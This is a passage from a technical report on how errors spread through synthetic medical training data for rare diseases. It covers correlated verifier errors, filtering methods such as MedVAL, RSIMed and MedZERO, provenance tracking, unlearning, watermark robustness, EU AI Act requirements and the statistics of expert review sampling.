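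Choosing an unrelated verifier doesn't guarantee independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. In a larger set of 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random choice. Some of this agreement is expected because some wrong options are more tempting than others. But models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Using one model's answers to grade others overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, especially related models.

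*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured the same problem in models that judge which of two responses is better. It tested ten judges, made by pairing each of five open models with two prompts. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21, so the ten provided only as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges, by the design-effect formula used earlier for copied records.

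Three stronger judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Errors were about as correlated between judges from different companies as between judges from the same company.

The filtering formula shows how much correlated errors weaken a check. Suppose one such judge labels the pairs and a second accepts a label only if it agrees. Each is wrong 8% of the time. If their errors were independent, the second judge would pass 8% of the first one's mistakes, and 0.75% of the accepted labels would be wrong. With a correlation of 0.56, the second judge passes about 60% of those mistakes, and 5.1% of the accepted labels are wrong.

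Weaker open judges shared few errors with the strong ones (the average correlation was 0.07), and adding five of them to six strong judges roughly doubled the independent evidence. But the weaker judges also made more errors, so on the main test a majority vote of the mixed group was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strongest judges alone.

A different type of judge may not help either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, a cheaper and faster kind of judge. Shared training habits could explain this, but so could disagreement among the human raters who supplied the reference scores.

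Using a different model to select examples does not always work better. In an experiment by Feng and colleagues, Llama-2 wrote news summaries, and a model trained on the summaries that Llama-2 selected did better than one trained on those selected by the stronger Llama-3. It is safest to measure w directly on trusted examples, as Hossain and colleagues recommend for judges, but a rare domain has few such examples to spare.

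### Checking a text against its source

Some of the best measurements of medical verifiers come from Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2025), in *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models*. They had language models perform six tasks, such as summarising radiology reports and translating hospital notes into Spanish, and told the models to insert errors of varying severity into some outputs. Twelve physicians then rated the risk of 840 outputs, and mostly agreed when several of them rated the same one.

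The team's method, MedVAL, trains a model to spot such errors without physicians' labels. One model writes correct and deliberately damaged texts, and a validator estimates how bad the damage is. Training uses only the examples on which the two closely agree. This filter helped even when a model taught itself. The smallest model's score for grading risk rose from 12.8% to 22.1% with the filter and only to 13.6% without it, although the filter kept only 3% of the examples.

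The table shows how well five verifiers separated safe outputs from unsafe ones. The last column applies the filtering formula, assuming that 20% of the generated texts are unsafe.

| Verifier | Unsafe outputs caught | Safe outputs kept | Error rate after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.6% | 96.0% | 19.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B with MedVAL | 91.9% | 56.0% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3-4B with MedVAL | 83.9% | 75.2% | 5.1% |
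| GPT-4o | 83.5% | 86.1% | 4.6% |
| GPT-4o with MedVAL | 79.2% | 90.6% | 5.4% |

The untrained Llama model keeps nearly all the safe texts but is almost useless as a filter. After training, it catches most of the unsafe texts but discards 44% of the safe ones. In a rare class, the discarded safe texts could include most of those about unusual patients. MedVAL made GPT-4o more lenient, so it kept more safe texts and missed more unsafe ones.

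These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. But errors inserted on instruction may be easier to spot than errors a model makes because it has learned something false. "Safe" also includes texts with minor errors.

The more serious limitation is that MedVAL mostly checks whether a text agrees with its source. Such a check can catch errors that the generator adds, but not errors already in the source. If a language model faithfully rewrote the hospital's mislabelled record 248 times, every version would agree with the original. The verifier would pass the false records as often as the true ones, so w would equal r and the error rate would not change.

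Only one of the six tasks, answering questions about medication, required the verifier to rely on just the question and its own knowledge. GPT-4o with MedVAL graded risk better on this task than on any other. But common medication questions are a favourable case, because a model is likely to know the answers.

### Checking against published evidence

A verifier can look for evidence outside the seed. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RSIMed*, built a system that does this while a model trains itself to diagnose rare diseases. It uses copies of one model in several roles:

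1. A real hospital admission from the training data serves as the seed.
2. A proposer writes ten search queries about the case, without seeing the recorded diagnosis, and retrieves 16 passages for each from a database of 57 million medical and general texts.
3. From these passages, the proposer writes a question and a reference answer.
4. A validator retrieves three more passages and rejects the task if it is incoherent or if they directly contradict the answer.
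5. A solver, the only copy that learns, answers each accepted task eight times without seeing the passages.
6. A judge compares these answers with the reference answer, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely.

The proposer also receives the solver's past results on similar questions. It targets tasks that the solver gets right about half the time, and prioritises topics that the solver has failed or not yet tried.

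Before this loop starts, the solver trains on labelled cases, a step the team calls a warm start. The base model receives each recorded diagnosis and writes reasoning that leads to it. As discussed earlier, this kind of request can produce a persuasive argument for a wrong diagnosis. The main training also includes the labelled cases.

The team tested a 27-billion-parameter model on 2,452 other admissions and measured accuracy as the share of cases in which its diagnosis matched the recorded one.

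| Training | Highest reported accuracy | Accuracy at end of run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.334 | – |
| Warm start only | 0.421 | – |
| Warm start, then labelled cases only | 0.463 | 0.133 |
| Warm start, then a fixed pool of 15,000 generated tasks | 0.441 | 0.359 |
| Warm start, then new generated tasks throughout | 0.516 | 0.516 |

Continual generation produced the best model, and it was the only one of the three long runs in which the model did not get worse. Dai and colleagues attribute the declines in the other two to a lack of variety in the fixed data. They did not tune the training settings for any run, so better settings might have prevented some of the decline. Training on labelled cases and stopping at the right moment would have reached 0.463, about five percentage points below the full system.

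The recorded diagnoses are uncertain because the team selected cases by matching ICD codes to Orphanet, and such codes can be badly wrong, as Holly and colleagues found for spinal muscular atrophy. If the same coding habits affect the training and test cases, a model can score higher by learning those habits. The gain did not carry over to HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 physician-written tasks, where the fully trained model scored 0.280 and the untrained one 0.291.

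### An audit by another language model

Dai and colleagues tested the validator by having GPT-5.5-Chat assess samples of accepted and rejected tasks against freshly retrieved references, without access to the validator's decisions. GPT-5.5-Chat rated 84.1% of the accepted generated tasks as valid. The validator had kept 99.1% of all valid tasks.

These figures don't show how many errors the validator caught. In the filtering formula, r is 99.1% and the error rate after filtering is 15.9%, but the audit doesn't report e or w, so the published results are consistent with both of the following cases. If the validator passed every invalid task, the proposer's original error rate was 15.8% and the check removed no errors. If it passed half of them, the original rate was about 27% and the check removed half of the errors.

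w could be high because the validator accepts a task when the evidence is inconclusive, when the search finds no passages, and even when the check fails to return a verdict. The team made it lenient to keep the tasks varied. A false answer about a well-documented disease will often contradict one of the three retrieved passages. But if a disease has few published reports, the search may find nothing relevant, in which case the validator accepts the false answer.

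The audit may miss the same cases, because the 84.1% excludes tasks that GPT-5.5-Chat rated as uncertain. Thin literature is an obvious reason for uncertainty, so the tasks that the validator is most likely to accept wrongly are also the most likely to be excluded. The sample had 147 accepted generated tasks before these exclusions, so chance alone could move the figure by about six percentage points either way.

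The auditor is also a language model, and may miss the same errors as the Qwen model that wrote and validated the tasks. In a separate test, GPT-5.5 answered tasks written by the Qwen model. Its answers matched 97.8% of the reference answers on multiple-choice tasks and 84.9% on short-answer tasks. Matching answers can still be wrong, and a mismatch may only mean that the question has several defensible answers. The test is still useful because it depends less on what the search found.

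### Why did accuracy rise with invalid tasks in the mix?

About one accepted task in six was invalid, yet the model became better at diagnosis. One likely reason is that RSIMed compares each answer's score with the average for the same task, so the solver learns nothing from a task when all eight answers score equally. If a reference answer is false and the solver never gives it, all eight answers get similarly low scores, so the false answer has little effect. A model trained to copy the reference answers directly would reproduce every false one.

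The protection weakens when the solver shares the mistake. Suppose two of its eight answers match a false reference answer and, for simplicity, each match scores 1 and everything else 0. The two false answers then get a training weight of +1.7, and the other six, including any correct ones, get −0.6. Shared mistakes are likely because the proposer is a copy of the solver's base model. The feedback could even favour them. A question looks ideally difficult if the solver alternates between the truth and a shared falsehood, and a topic looks like a weakness that needs more questions if the solver's answers repeatedly differ from false reference answers.

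Another reason is that a correct task can be too easy to be useful. When Dai and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write the tasks, the solver got most of them right in all eight attempts. Only 22% of GPT-5.5's short-answer tasks produced a mix of right and wrong answers, compared with 36% of the self-written ones. Without the warm start, self-written tasks led to an accuracy of 0.350 and GPT-5.5's tasks to 0.343. The difference is small, but it suggests that harder tasks can make up for some extra errors.

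The invalid tasks probably also differed from one another, since the proposer wrote them from many seeds and passages. Varied errors partly cancel out, unlike hundreds of copies of one wrong record. The proposer also never sees the recorded diagnosis, so a false one does not pass directly into the generated tasks. But the labelled cases enter the training pool without validation, and any false diagnoses in them enter too.

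Finally, much of the improvement came from the warm start, which accounts for 8.7 of the 18.2 percentage points gained. Without the warm start, training on self-written tasks raised accuracy by only 1.6 points.

Nobody has trained the same model without the invalid tasks, so we don't know how much they hurt its performance. It is also unclear whether the gains extended to the rarest diseases, because Dai and colleagues report accuracy by broad group, such as cancers or blood disorders, and not by how much has been written about each disease. More than a third of the generated tasks they classified had no identifiable link to the seed's diagnosis. In one example, an admission recorded as epilepsy led to four questions about alcohol withdrawal, a common and well-documented cause of seizures.

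### Filtering by agreement

MedZERO also has a model write its own medical questions, but it selects them by how often the model's answers agree. One model, the Examiner, writes a question, a set of possible answers and some related medical facts. Another, the Reasoner, answers nine times without seeing the options, and a third model matches each answer to an option. The system keeps the question if the most common option accounts for 30% to 80% of the matched answers. Agreement below 30% suggests the question is too hard or unclear, and agreement above 80% suggests it is too easy.

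The system keeps the Examiner's facts in a temporary store while the Examiner learns to write questions, then deletes the store. The trained Examiner writes a new batch of questions, and only facts attached to questions that pass the agreement test enter the permanent store that the Reasoner can search. This keeps many early mistakes from affecting later rounds.

The table shows average scores for a model with 4 billion parameters on five medical tests under different storage rules.

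| Facts kept permanently | Number of facts | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 26.5% |
| All | 5,014 | 29.8% |
| Those that pass the agreement test | 2,599 | 33.5% |
| A random selection | 2,599 | 22.7% |

Selection mattered more than quantity, but agreement among answers doesn't guarantee that they are correct. If six of the nine answers name the same wrong disease, the question passes with 67% agreement. Training then rewards the Reasoner for matching its most common answer and for citing supporting evidence, so it may become more certain of the mistake. If all nine answers are wrong in the same way, the upper limit on agreement removes the question, so training neither reinforces nor corrects the error.

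An audit of 200 retained questions from each of three versions found that every question had a correct answer among its options. It didn't test whether the most common answer was correct or whether the stored facts were true. *MedZERO* acknowledges that wrong evidence and biased selection can still introduce lasting mistakes.

### When a filter removes useful examples

Filtering can also make a model worse by changing which examples remain. *TriageRAG* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) studied models that answer questions using retrieved passages. Such a model can write practice questions from a collection of texts. An existing method called SimRAG is meant to remove badly written questions by keeping a question only if a search for it finds the passage it came from.

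In medicine, the search found the source passage for only 48% of the questions. The filter therefore discarded about half of them, including every question whose retrieved passages did not contain the answer. The remaining examples trained the model to always rely on the retrieved passages.

TriageRAG tests the model on each question with and without retrieved passages, then gives more weight to questions the model got wrong even though the passages contained the answer. It also includes some questions for which the search missed the answer, and trains the model to answer them anyway. The table compares average accuracy after one round. All the methods started from the same generated questions, each of which the model could answer when shown the source passage.

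| Choice of training questions | Medicine | Science | Computer science |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions from the domain | 64.0% | 86.0% | 61.9% |
| SimRAG's filter | 63.7% | 85.7% | 61.8% |
| Random | 64.2% | 87.5% | 67.6% |
| TriageRAG | 64.8% | 87.6% | 68.2% |
| TriageRAG, with missing passages added | 63.7% | 84.3% | 61.9% |

Random choice beat the filter in all three fields, by almost six percentage points in computer science but only half a point in medicine. The last row suggests why, because nearly all of TriageRAG's advantage disappeared when Varshney and Yadav added the missing source passages, so that the model again saw only helpful evidence. Repeating the main comparisons with two more random starting points gave the same pattern.

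This kind of filter probably removes questions about rare diseases most often, because few passages cover them and a search is less likely to find the right one. Keeping those questions is also risky. TriageRAG teaches a model to answer when the evidence is missing instead of admitting that it doesn't know, and Varshney and Yadav cite earlier work showing that training on unfamiliar facts encourages models to fabricate.

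## Can records of origin trace and remove the copies?

Suppose a genetic test shows that the patient in the hospital's mislabeled rare-disease record has a common illness. By then, the training set may contain 249 examples based on that record, and a check that compares each text with its source would have passed them all. A record of origin, or provenance, lists where each training example came from and what the developer did to it. The developer can't use it to detect the error, but can use it to find the examples based on the mislabeled record once the error is known.

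### What the record needs to contain

If the developer only copied the seed, a search for identical text would find all 249 appearances. If a language model instead wrote 248 variants with new ages, wording and blood values, the text alone may not show that they came from the seed, so each variant's record needs a link to it. Other fields in the record help with other kinds of faults.

| Field | What it lets the developer do |
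|---|---|
| Identifier of every seed | Find all examples derived from a wrong record |
| Source passage | Check whether the generator misread the seed |
| Generator and exact version | Find all examples from a faulty generator |
| Prompt and settings | Find examples affected by a bad instruction |
| Checks passed, with scores | Recheck examples if a verifier proves too lenient |
| Reviewer | Recheck one person's decisions |
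| Date | Find examples made before a correction |
| Training runs that used the example | Find the models that learned from it |

*NeMo Data Designer* (2026), which describes software for generating synthetic data, also recommends keeping rejected examples during development. In a rare domain, developers could check these and find that a filter had removed every example of an unusual patient.

In practice, records of origin often have gaps. Chang and Zhu (2026), in *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution*, audited their own company's synthetic recordings of Japanese care workers handing over to colleagues. The recordings came from a few dozen hand-written scenarios, and each version of the training set had a fixed list of contents. But the logs identified the generators only by aliases, which can point to a different model after an update, and the recordings carried no note of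 which speech software or code had produced them. The company could therefore trace a bad scenario more reliably than a bad version of a generator.

Chang and Zhu also want every link to be labeled with its type. An example generated from a seed inherits the seed's errors, but one that was matched to the seed later because they look alike may not.

### What deletion repairs

Deleting the 249 examples leaves 9,711 rare records from 39 patients, so the classes stay nearly balanced. The developer can then add the original record back once, with the correct label. The next model trains on 31 matching records, all with the common label, and the risk estimate for such patients falls from 89% to almost zero.

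Removing the copies doesn't change the old model or the labels it has already produced. In the self-training example, the old model gave 310 similar patients a false rare label. Their records weren't generated from the wrong seed, so a search by seed would miss them. To correct these labels, the developer has to know which model produced each pseudo-label and what data that model was trained on, then label the patients again with a new model.

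Retraining a small classifier on 20,000 records is cheap, but according to *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026), retraining a large language model from scratch can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A hospital that has only fine-tuned such a model can instead go back to the version it started from and repeat the fine-tuning.

*Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) describes dividing the data into parts, called shards, and training a separate model on each, so that a deletion requires retraining only the affected part. With ten shards, this would help only if all 249 examples were in the same one. If the developer had distributed them at random, every shard would almost certainly contain some. Even with careful grouping, each model would learn from only about four rare patients. The method also has to be in place before training starts.

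Machine unlearning is meant to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) calls retraining the gold standard and notes that an early attempt to make a model forget the Harry Potter books left traces of them. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* warns that standard tests can exaggerate success because they ignore the many ways of asking for the same knowledge. According to Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, testing the model alone also cannot show that the information is gone from connected databases or that it will not return after a later update.

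Even retraining a model without a claim's source may not remove the claim. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained small language models on Wikipedia with and without the sentences that supported certain facts. Of 3,221 facts that the text covered reasonably well, the model trained on all the text got roughly 660 right. The model trained without the supporting sentences still got about 400 of those 660 right. The filter may have missed some sentences, and the model may have guessed from related information. A false symptom could likewise remain after its seed is deleted, especially if the generator's training text also contained it.

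### Examples with several parents

SMOTE makes each synthetic point from two records, and a language model's prompt may include several. Suppose the hospital's generator writes each new case from five rare records chosen at random from the previous generation. In the first expanded set, 2.5% of the rare records come from the wrong seed. In the second generation, 12% have that seed among their ancestors (1 − 0.975⁵). The share rises to 47% in the third generation and 96% in the fourth.

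Deleting every descendant would by then remove almost the whole class, although the wrong seed contributed little to most of these records. If all five parents contribute equally, the seed's average contribution stays at 2.5% in every generation. The developer could delete only the closest descendants and recheck the rest, but a distant one may still contain the false detail in full. For interpolated points, discarding everything and generating again from the 39 correct records is simpler and takes almost no computation. Model-written cases that specialists have already reviewed are much more expensive to replace.

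Some methods can record the origin of each part of an example. *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (2026) does this for mixed images by recording which label each pixel belongs to. A case history that a language model has written from five patients can't be divided by source in this way.

Developers who use published data sets also inherit the sources those sets were built from. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) had language models read the documentation of 83 widely used training sets and trace their sources, with people checking uncertain cases. This produced a family tree of 430 data sets and 971 links. In one collection, 46% of the examples were redundant because the same source had entered by more than one route. A hospital that combined two such collections could count the same seed twice without noticing. Because the tree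 links only whole data sets, developers can't use it to find the descendants of a single record.

### Splitting by seed and capping each seed

The seed identifier also helps prevent test-set leakage, because a developer can keep everything derived from one seed in the same part of the split. Chang and Zhu's first training set contained 221 recordings from 32 scenarios. They assigned 20 scenarios to training, six to development and six to final testing, so no scenario appeared in more than one part.

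As with SMOTE, the data is hard to split after generation if synthetic examples derive from several originals. With enough mixing, these examples link all 40 patients into one group that can't be divided, so the split has to come before generation.

*How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to generating data from private records, describes another mistake, in which a team trains a model on synthetic data but evaluates it on the records used to generate that data. Published data sets can cause the same problem. Li and colleagues found that one mathematics training set contained 38% of the problems in the Omni-Math benchmark. The training set's developers had not deliberately included the benchmark, and the problems had arrived through other data sets.

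Records of origin can also be used to cap the number of examples derived from any one seed. The table shows the hospital's data under different caps, with 30 correctly labelled common records that match the mislabelled one.

| Maximum examples per seed | Rare class's share of training data | Wrong seed's share of training data | Estimated risk for matching patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 249 (full balancing) | 50% | 1.25% | 89% |
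| 50 | 17% | 0.42% | 63% |
| 10 | 3.9% | 0.10% | 25% |
| 1 (no amplification) | 0.4% | 0.01% | 3% |

The estimate falls below 50% only when the cap is below 30, the number of matching common records, and the developer doesn't know that number in advance. A lower cap also reduces the weight of the 39 correct records. Caps are easier to justify when some seeds would otherwise contribute far more than others, as happens with boosting. Guo and colleagues' limit of four responses per question was such a cap, but they did not test whether it limited the spread of errors.

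A cap works only if it counts the seed and all of its descendants. *How to DP-fy Your Data* points out that training on both real records and synthetic versions of them can give those records too much weight. The guide recommends tracking whole data sets, which would reveal this overlap but not the contribution of a single patient.

### How much of a generated corpus is new?

Unplanned copies can far outnumber planned ones. Lazem and Teahan (2026), in *How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?*, measured this in the output of a system that extracts information from published case reports. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model turned 167,034 patient narratives into ten kinds of text, including summaries, medication lists, and questions with answers, and a second model checked its work. The researchers classified all 2.51 billion tokens by origin.

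| Origin | Million tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Patient narratives, counted once | 104.2 | 4.2% |
| Generated text, first appearance | 168.5 | 6.7% |
| Further copies of the narratives | 1,695.2 | 67.5% |
| Repeated generated text | 298.3 | 11.9% |
| Identifiers and other structure | 244.6 | 9.7% |

Only 10.9% of the corpus was unique content. Most of the repetition arose because the system attached the patient's narrative, or part of it, to every fact it extracted. On average, a narrative appeared 42.8 times among one patient's items. This accidental amplification was greater for long, complex cases because they yielded more items. Each patient also had one summary with no narrative attached, and these summaries contained almost no repetition.

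To test whether repetition mattered, Lazem and Teahan trained a clinical language model once on text from the full corpus and once on an equal amount from a de-duplicated version, then compared how well the two models recognised disease names in research abstracts. De-duplication raised the F1 score from 0.672 to 0.701 on one benchmark and from 0.603 to 0.617 on another. For rare diseases, the score rose by 0.012 on the first benchmark and fell by 0.012 on the second, so de-duplication had no reliable benefit there. They did not check whether the generated text was correct.

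The results show why a single "real" or "synthetic" label per record is too coarse. About 72% of the tokens in this corpus come from the original case reports. That is within the 50–75% of real data that He and colleagues recommend, but most of that text is repeated copies of the same narratives. Someone who inspected records one at a time would not notice the repetition, because each record looks normal.

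De-duplication can also destroy the links between a sentence and its sources. Lazem and Teahan's method counts the first appearance of a generated sentence as unique and later ones as duplicates, even if they concern different patients. If a developer keeps only the first and its patient's record later proves wrong, deleting that patient's text would also remove a sentence that 50 other patients' records supported. The surviving copy should therefore carry the identifiers of all its sources. The record of origin also has to mark deliberate copies, or a routine clean-up would reduce the hospital's 9,960 rare records to 40 again.

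### Marking text that a model wrote

Hospitals often have no record of where the text that enters their files during ordinary work came from. Shih (2026), in *Clinical Model Autophagy*, proposes a Data Purity Standard to address this. Software would automatically mark every AI-assisted entry in a patient's record, either with a watermark in the wording or with a signed tag attached to the file. Hospitals would also keep "Human Vaults", separate stores of finalised documents that doctors had produced without generative AI, such as pathology reports and signed discharge summaries. Developers would use the vaults to train and recalibrate medical models.

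The article is a viewpoint in *JMIR Medical Informatics* and contains no experiment. Shih calls the proposal exploratory and lists several obstacles, including the cost of adapting old record systems, the loss of usable data, and the risk that busy doctors approve documents without reading them properly. Shih also treats collapse as the inevitable result of training on synthetic data, but that claim is too strong given the experiments in which developers kept the old data. The vault would not exclude the hospital's wrong record, because a human wrote and signed it.

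Watermarks also weaken when people edit the text. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) describes a common design in which the generator secretly divides its vocabulary into green and red tokens and favours the green ones. A detector that knows the division counts the green tokens. Suppose half the vocabulary is green and a watermarked text of 200 tokens contains 140 green ones. An unmarked text would almost never contain that many by chance. If a doctor rewrites half of the text, the count drops to about 120, which an unmarked text reaches about once in 350 cases. A 40-token report with 28 green tokens is even weaker evidence, because an unmarked report of that length reaches that count about once in 120 cases. Many clinical notes are that short.

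Tests with automatic paraphrasing confirm the problem. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), one language model rewrote watermarked text from two others while largely keeping its meaning. The detector recognised only 34.9% of the texts from one model and 57.0% from the other, while it wrongly flagged at most 1.1% of unmarked paraphrases. A newer method in *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) survived paraphrasing better than a standard watermark. But *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* cites a proof that no strong watermark can survive unlimited rewriting. Heavy editing is a realistic concern because the physicians in He's study changed more than half of the text in even the best generated summaries.

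A watermark lies in the choice of words, so it survives when someone copies the exact text elsewhere, while a tag attached to the file may be lost. Watermarked text can also leave detectable traces in a model trained on it, according to *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025). But an ordinary watermark of this kind identifies text from a particular generator and contains no information about the seed.

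### Working back from a model's mistake

Sometimes the first sign of trouble is a wrong answer from a trained model. Training-data attribution tries to find the examples responsible. One popular method, the influence function, estimates how an answer would change if the model had trained without a given example:

influence = g(answer) · H⁻¹ · g(example)

Here g is the gradient for the answer or the example, and H describes how the training error curves around the trained model. An example scores highly if learning it also makes the answer more likely. For large models, H is too big to calculate exactly, so researchers approximate it.

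Sindlinger and colleagues tested three approximations on facts that a model learned only when the supporting sentences were in its training text. For each fact, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, they examined the ten sentences that each method ranked as most influential. At most 35% of these sentences mentioned both parts of the fact in one collection of text, and at most 26% did in the other. Many of the rest mentioned only one part. A developer investigating a false claim that a disease causes deafness might similarly get sentences that only name the disease. The models were small and trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens, so larger ones may behave differently.

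Copies are also difficult for this method to detect because it tests one example at a time. If the hospital removed one of the 249 wrong records, the estimated risk for matching patients would fall only from 89.25% to 89.21%. Each copy would look harmless, although removing all of them would solve the problem. With a record of seeds, the developer can retrain without the whole group and test its combined effect.

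*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that a single attribution method may give an incomplete picture, and that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever one supports their claim.

### What EU law requires

Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, the European Union's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to have suitable practices for data collection, origin, labelling and cleaning. They must also look for gaps and harmful biases, especially where a system's outputs influence later inputs, which can happen in self-training. The data must be free of errors only "to the best extent possible". The article doesn't require a link from each generated example to its seed, so a general description of the sources might satisfy it.

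These duties do not apply yet. The amending law of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by their own safety rules. A diagnostic model that counts as a medical device and needs an outside assessment would normally have the later date. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Most of the technical standards that would help developers comply are unfinished, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026.

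A separate duty to mark generated content already applies. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a machine-readable form. Systems released before August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The mark must disclose that the content is artificial, but it need not identify the records the content came from.

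## What can expert review catch, and at what cost?

A record of origin helps only after someone notices an error, and in a rare domain, noticing one usually takes a specialist. Under expert gating, data enter training only after a qualified person approves them. Specialists can read the seeds before amplification or the new records after generation. They can also test the trained model before release.

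### Where to put the gate

The hospital needs 9,920 generated records on top of its 40 real ones to balance its classes. The table estimates how long one specialist would take to read them, based on speeds from two studies. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (2026), Shen, Wu and colleagues timed radiologists proofreading short reports. In *CARE* (2026), clinicians compared AI-written summaries with their sources and edited them.

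| Records to read | At 109–193 seconds each (proofreading) | At 11.4 minutes each (comparing with a source) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 seeds | 1–2 hours | 8 hours |
| 300 generated records | 9–16 hours | 57 hours |
| 9,920 generated records | 302–532 hours | 1,885 hours |

Reading the seeds is a good use of time because correcting the one wrong record prevents 248 false ones. But the reviewer needs the evidence behind each record as well as its text. For *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026), two radiologists re-examined a set of chest X-rays. The original reports had omitted an enlarged heart in 43.8% of the cases where at least one radiologist saw it. Counting findings that only one radiologist saw probably inflates this figure, but nobody could have found the omissions from the reports alone.

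Seed review can't catch errors that the generator adds. Suppose the generator wrongly adds deafness to a tenth of the patient records it writes. None of the 40 seeds mentions deafness, so the reviewer approves all of them, and the model then learns a false symptom from 992 generated records. Seed review also can't reveal when the generator writes only textbook cases.

Testing the trained model can reveal the effect of an error from any source, including the generator's own training text. By then the developer has paid for generation and training, and a wrong answer doesn't identify the records responsible. Real test cases are also scarce, because the hospital has already used its 40 as seeds. Even if the model correctly diagnosed 40 new patients with the rare disease, its error rate on such patients could still be as high as 7%. Specialists can also question the model about the disease, but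 they could miss an error about deafness unless someone thinks to ask about it.

### What a clean sample proves

Since nobody can read all 9,920 generated records, the hospital could read a random sample and accept the batch if the sample contains no errors. Manufacturers call this acceptance sampling. If 1% of the records were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in 300 records drawn independently would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A sample of 300 with no errors therefore puts the error rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. For other sample sizes, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of records read.

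This assumes that the reviewer recognises every error. A reviewer who notices half of them can conclude only that the error rate is below about 2%.

How the hospital draws the sample matters just as much. Suppose the generator writes 248 variants of the first seed, then 248 of the second, and so on. The reviewer reads the first 300 records, which describe only two patients. If the wrong seed is equally likely to be anywhere in the list, there is a 95% chance that the sample contains none of its variants, although they make up 2.5% of the batch. A random sample of 300 from all 9,920 records would almost certainly include some.

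Reviewing a random sample puts an upper bound on the error rate of the batch it came from, even if the records are closely related. The sample is much weaker evidence about cases generated from other patients, because a generator that handles one variant of a seed correctly will probably handle the next one correctly too. The design effect roughly measures this difference. The table assumes a correlation of 0.5 between variants of the same seed and no errors among the 300 records.

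| Seeds covered | Records read per seed | Effective sample size | Upper limit on the error rate for other seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 1% |
| 40 | 7 or 8 | 71 | 4% |
| 10 | 30 | 19 | 14% |
| 2 | 150 | 4 | 53% |

The hospital has only 40 seeds, so the second row is the best it can do with 300 records.

Even within the batch, a low average error rate can hide a subtype with many errors. At an error rate of 1%, 99 records would be wrong, and all of them could describe the same unusual form of the disease. If only one seed represents that form, it has 248 variants, and a random sample of 300 records would include about seven or eight of them. Even if reviewers found no errors in those, up to a third of the variants could still be wrong.

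The hospital should therefore review a fixed number of records per seed, plus extra records from the rarest subtypes. Reading 29 variants without finding an error lowers the upper limit on a subtype's error rate to about 10%. If all 29 come from one patient, though, they show only how faithfully the generator varied that patient's record, and the subtype may look different in other patients.

### How many errors do two reviewers miss?

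If each reviewer misses 10% of errors and their misses are independent, two reviewers together miss 1%, provided that either one can reject a record. If both must reject it, 19% of the errors get through. Letting either reviewer reject a record also discards more correct records. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of them, again independently, the pair discards almost 10%.

Two reviewers who share a misconception miss more errors together than two whose mistakes are independent. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, both overlook the same error 1% of the time. But if both learned the same outdated diagnostic rule, which makes 5% of the errors look right to them, and their other misses are independent, together they miss about 5.3%, roughly five times as many.

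*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a classic software experiment in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of a program. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than chance predicted, because some cases are harder for everyone. Amoei and colleagues propose measuring how often a clinician and a model are wrong on the same cases, but they calculate that this takes a lot of data. In their example, a pair with independent errors would pass the proposed test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000, so a hospital with 40 patients with a rare condition can't establish that its reviewers' errors are independent.

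A miss rate of 10% is also optimistic. Shen and colleagues had 12 radiologists look for 64 planted errors in 100 reports. Residents found 36–53% of the errors, attending radiologists 66–70%, and senior radiologists 72–94%. Half of the errors were spelling mistakes or confusions of left and right, which take less medical knowledge to spot than an invented symptom. Two attending radiologists who each missed a third of the errors would both miss about 11% of them, even if their misses were independent.

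*Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* reports better results from another experiment, in which senior radiologists found 89.3% of the planted errors, and attending radiologists and residents found 80.0%. The fastest reader took 25.1 seconds per report, at a cost of $0.42. At that price, reading all 9,920 generated records once would cost about $4,200. Specialists would need far longer if they had to compare each record with its seed.

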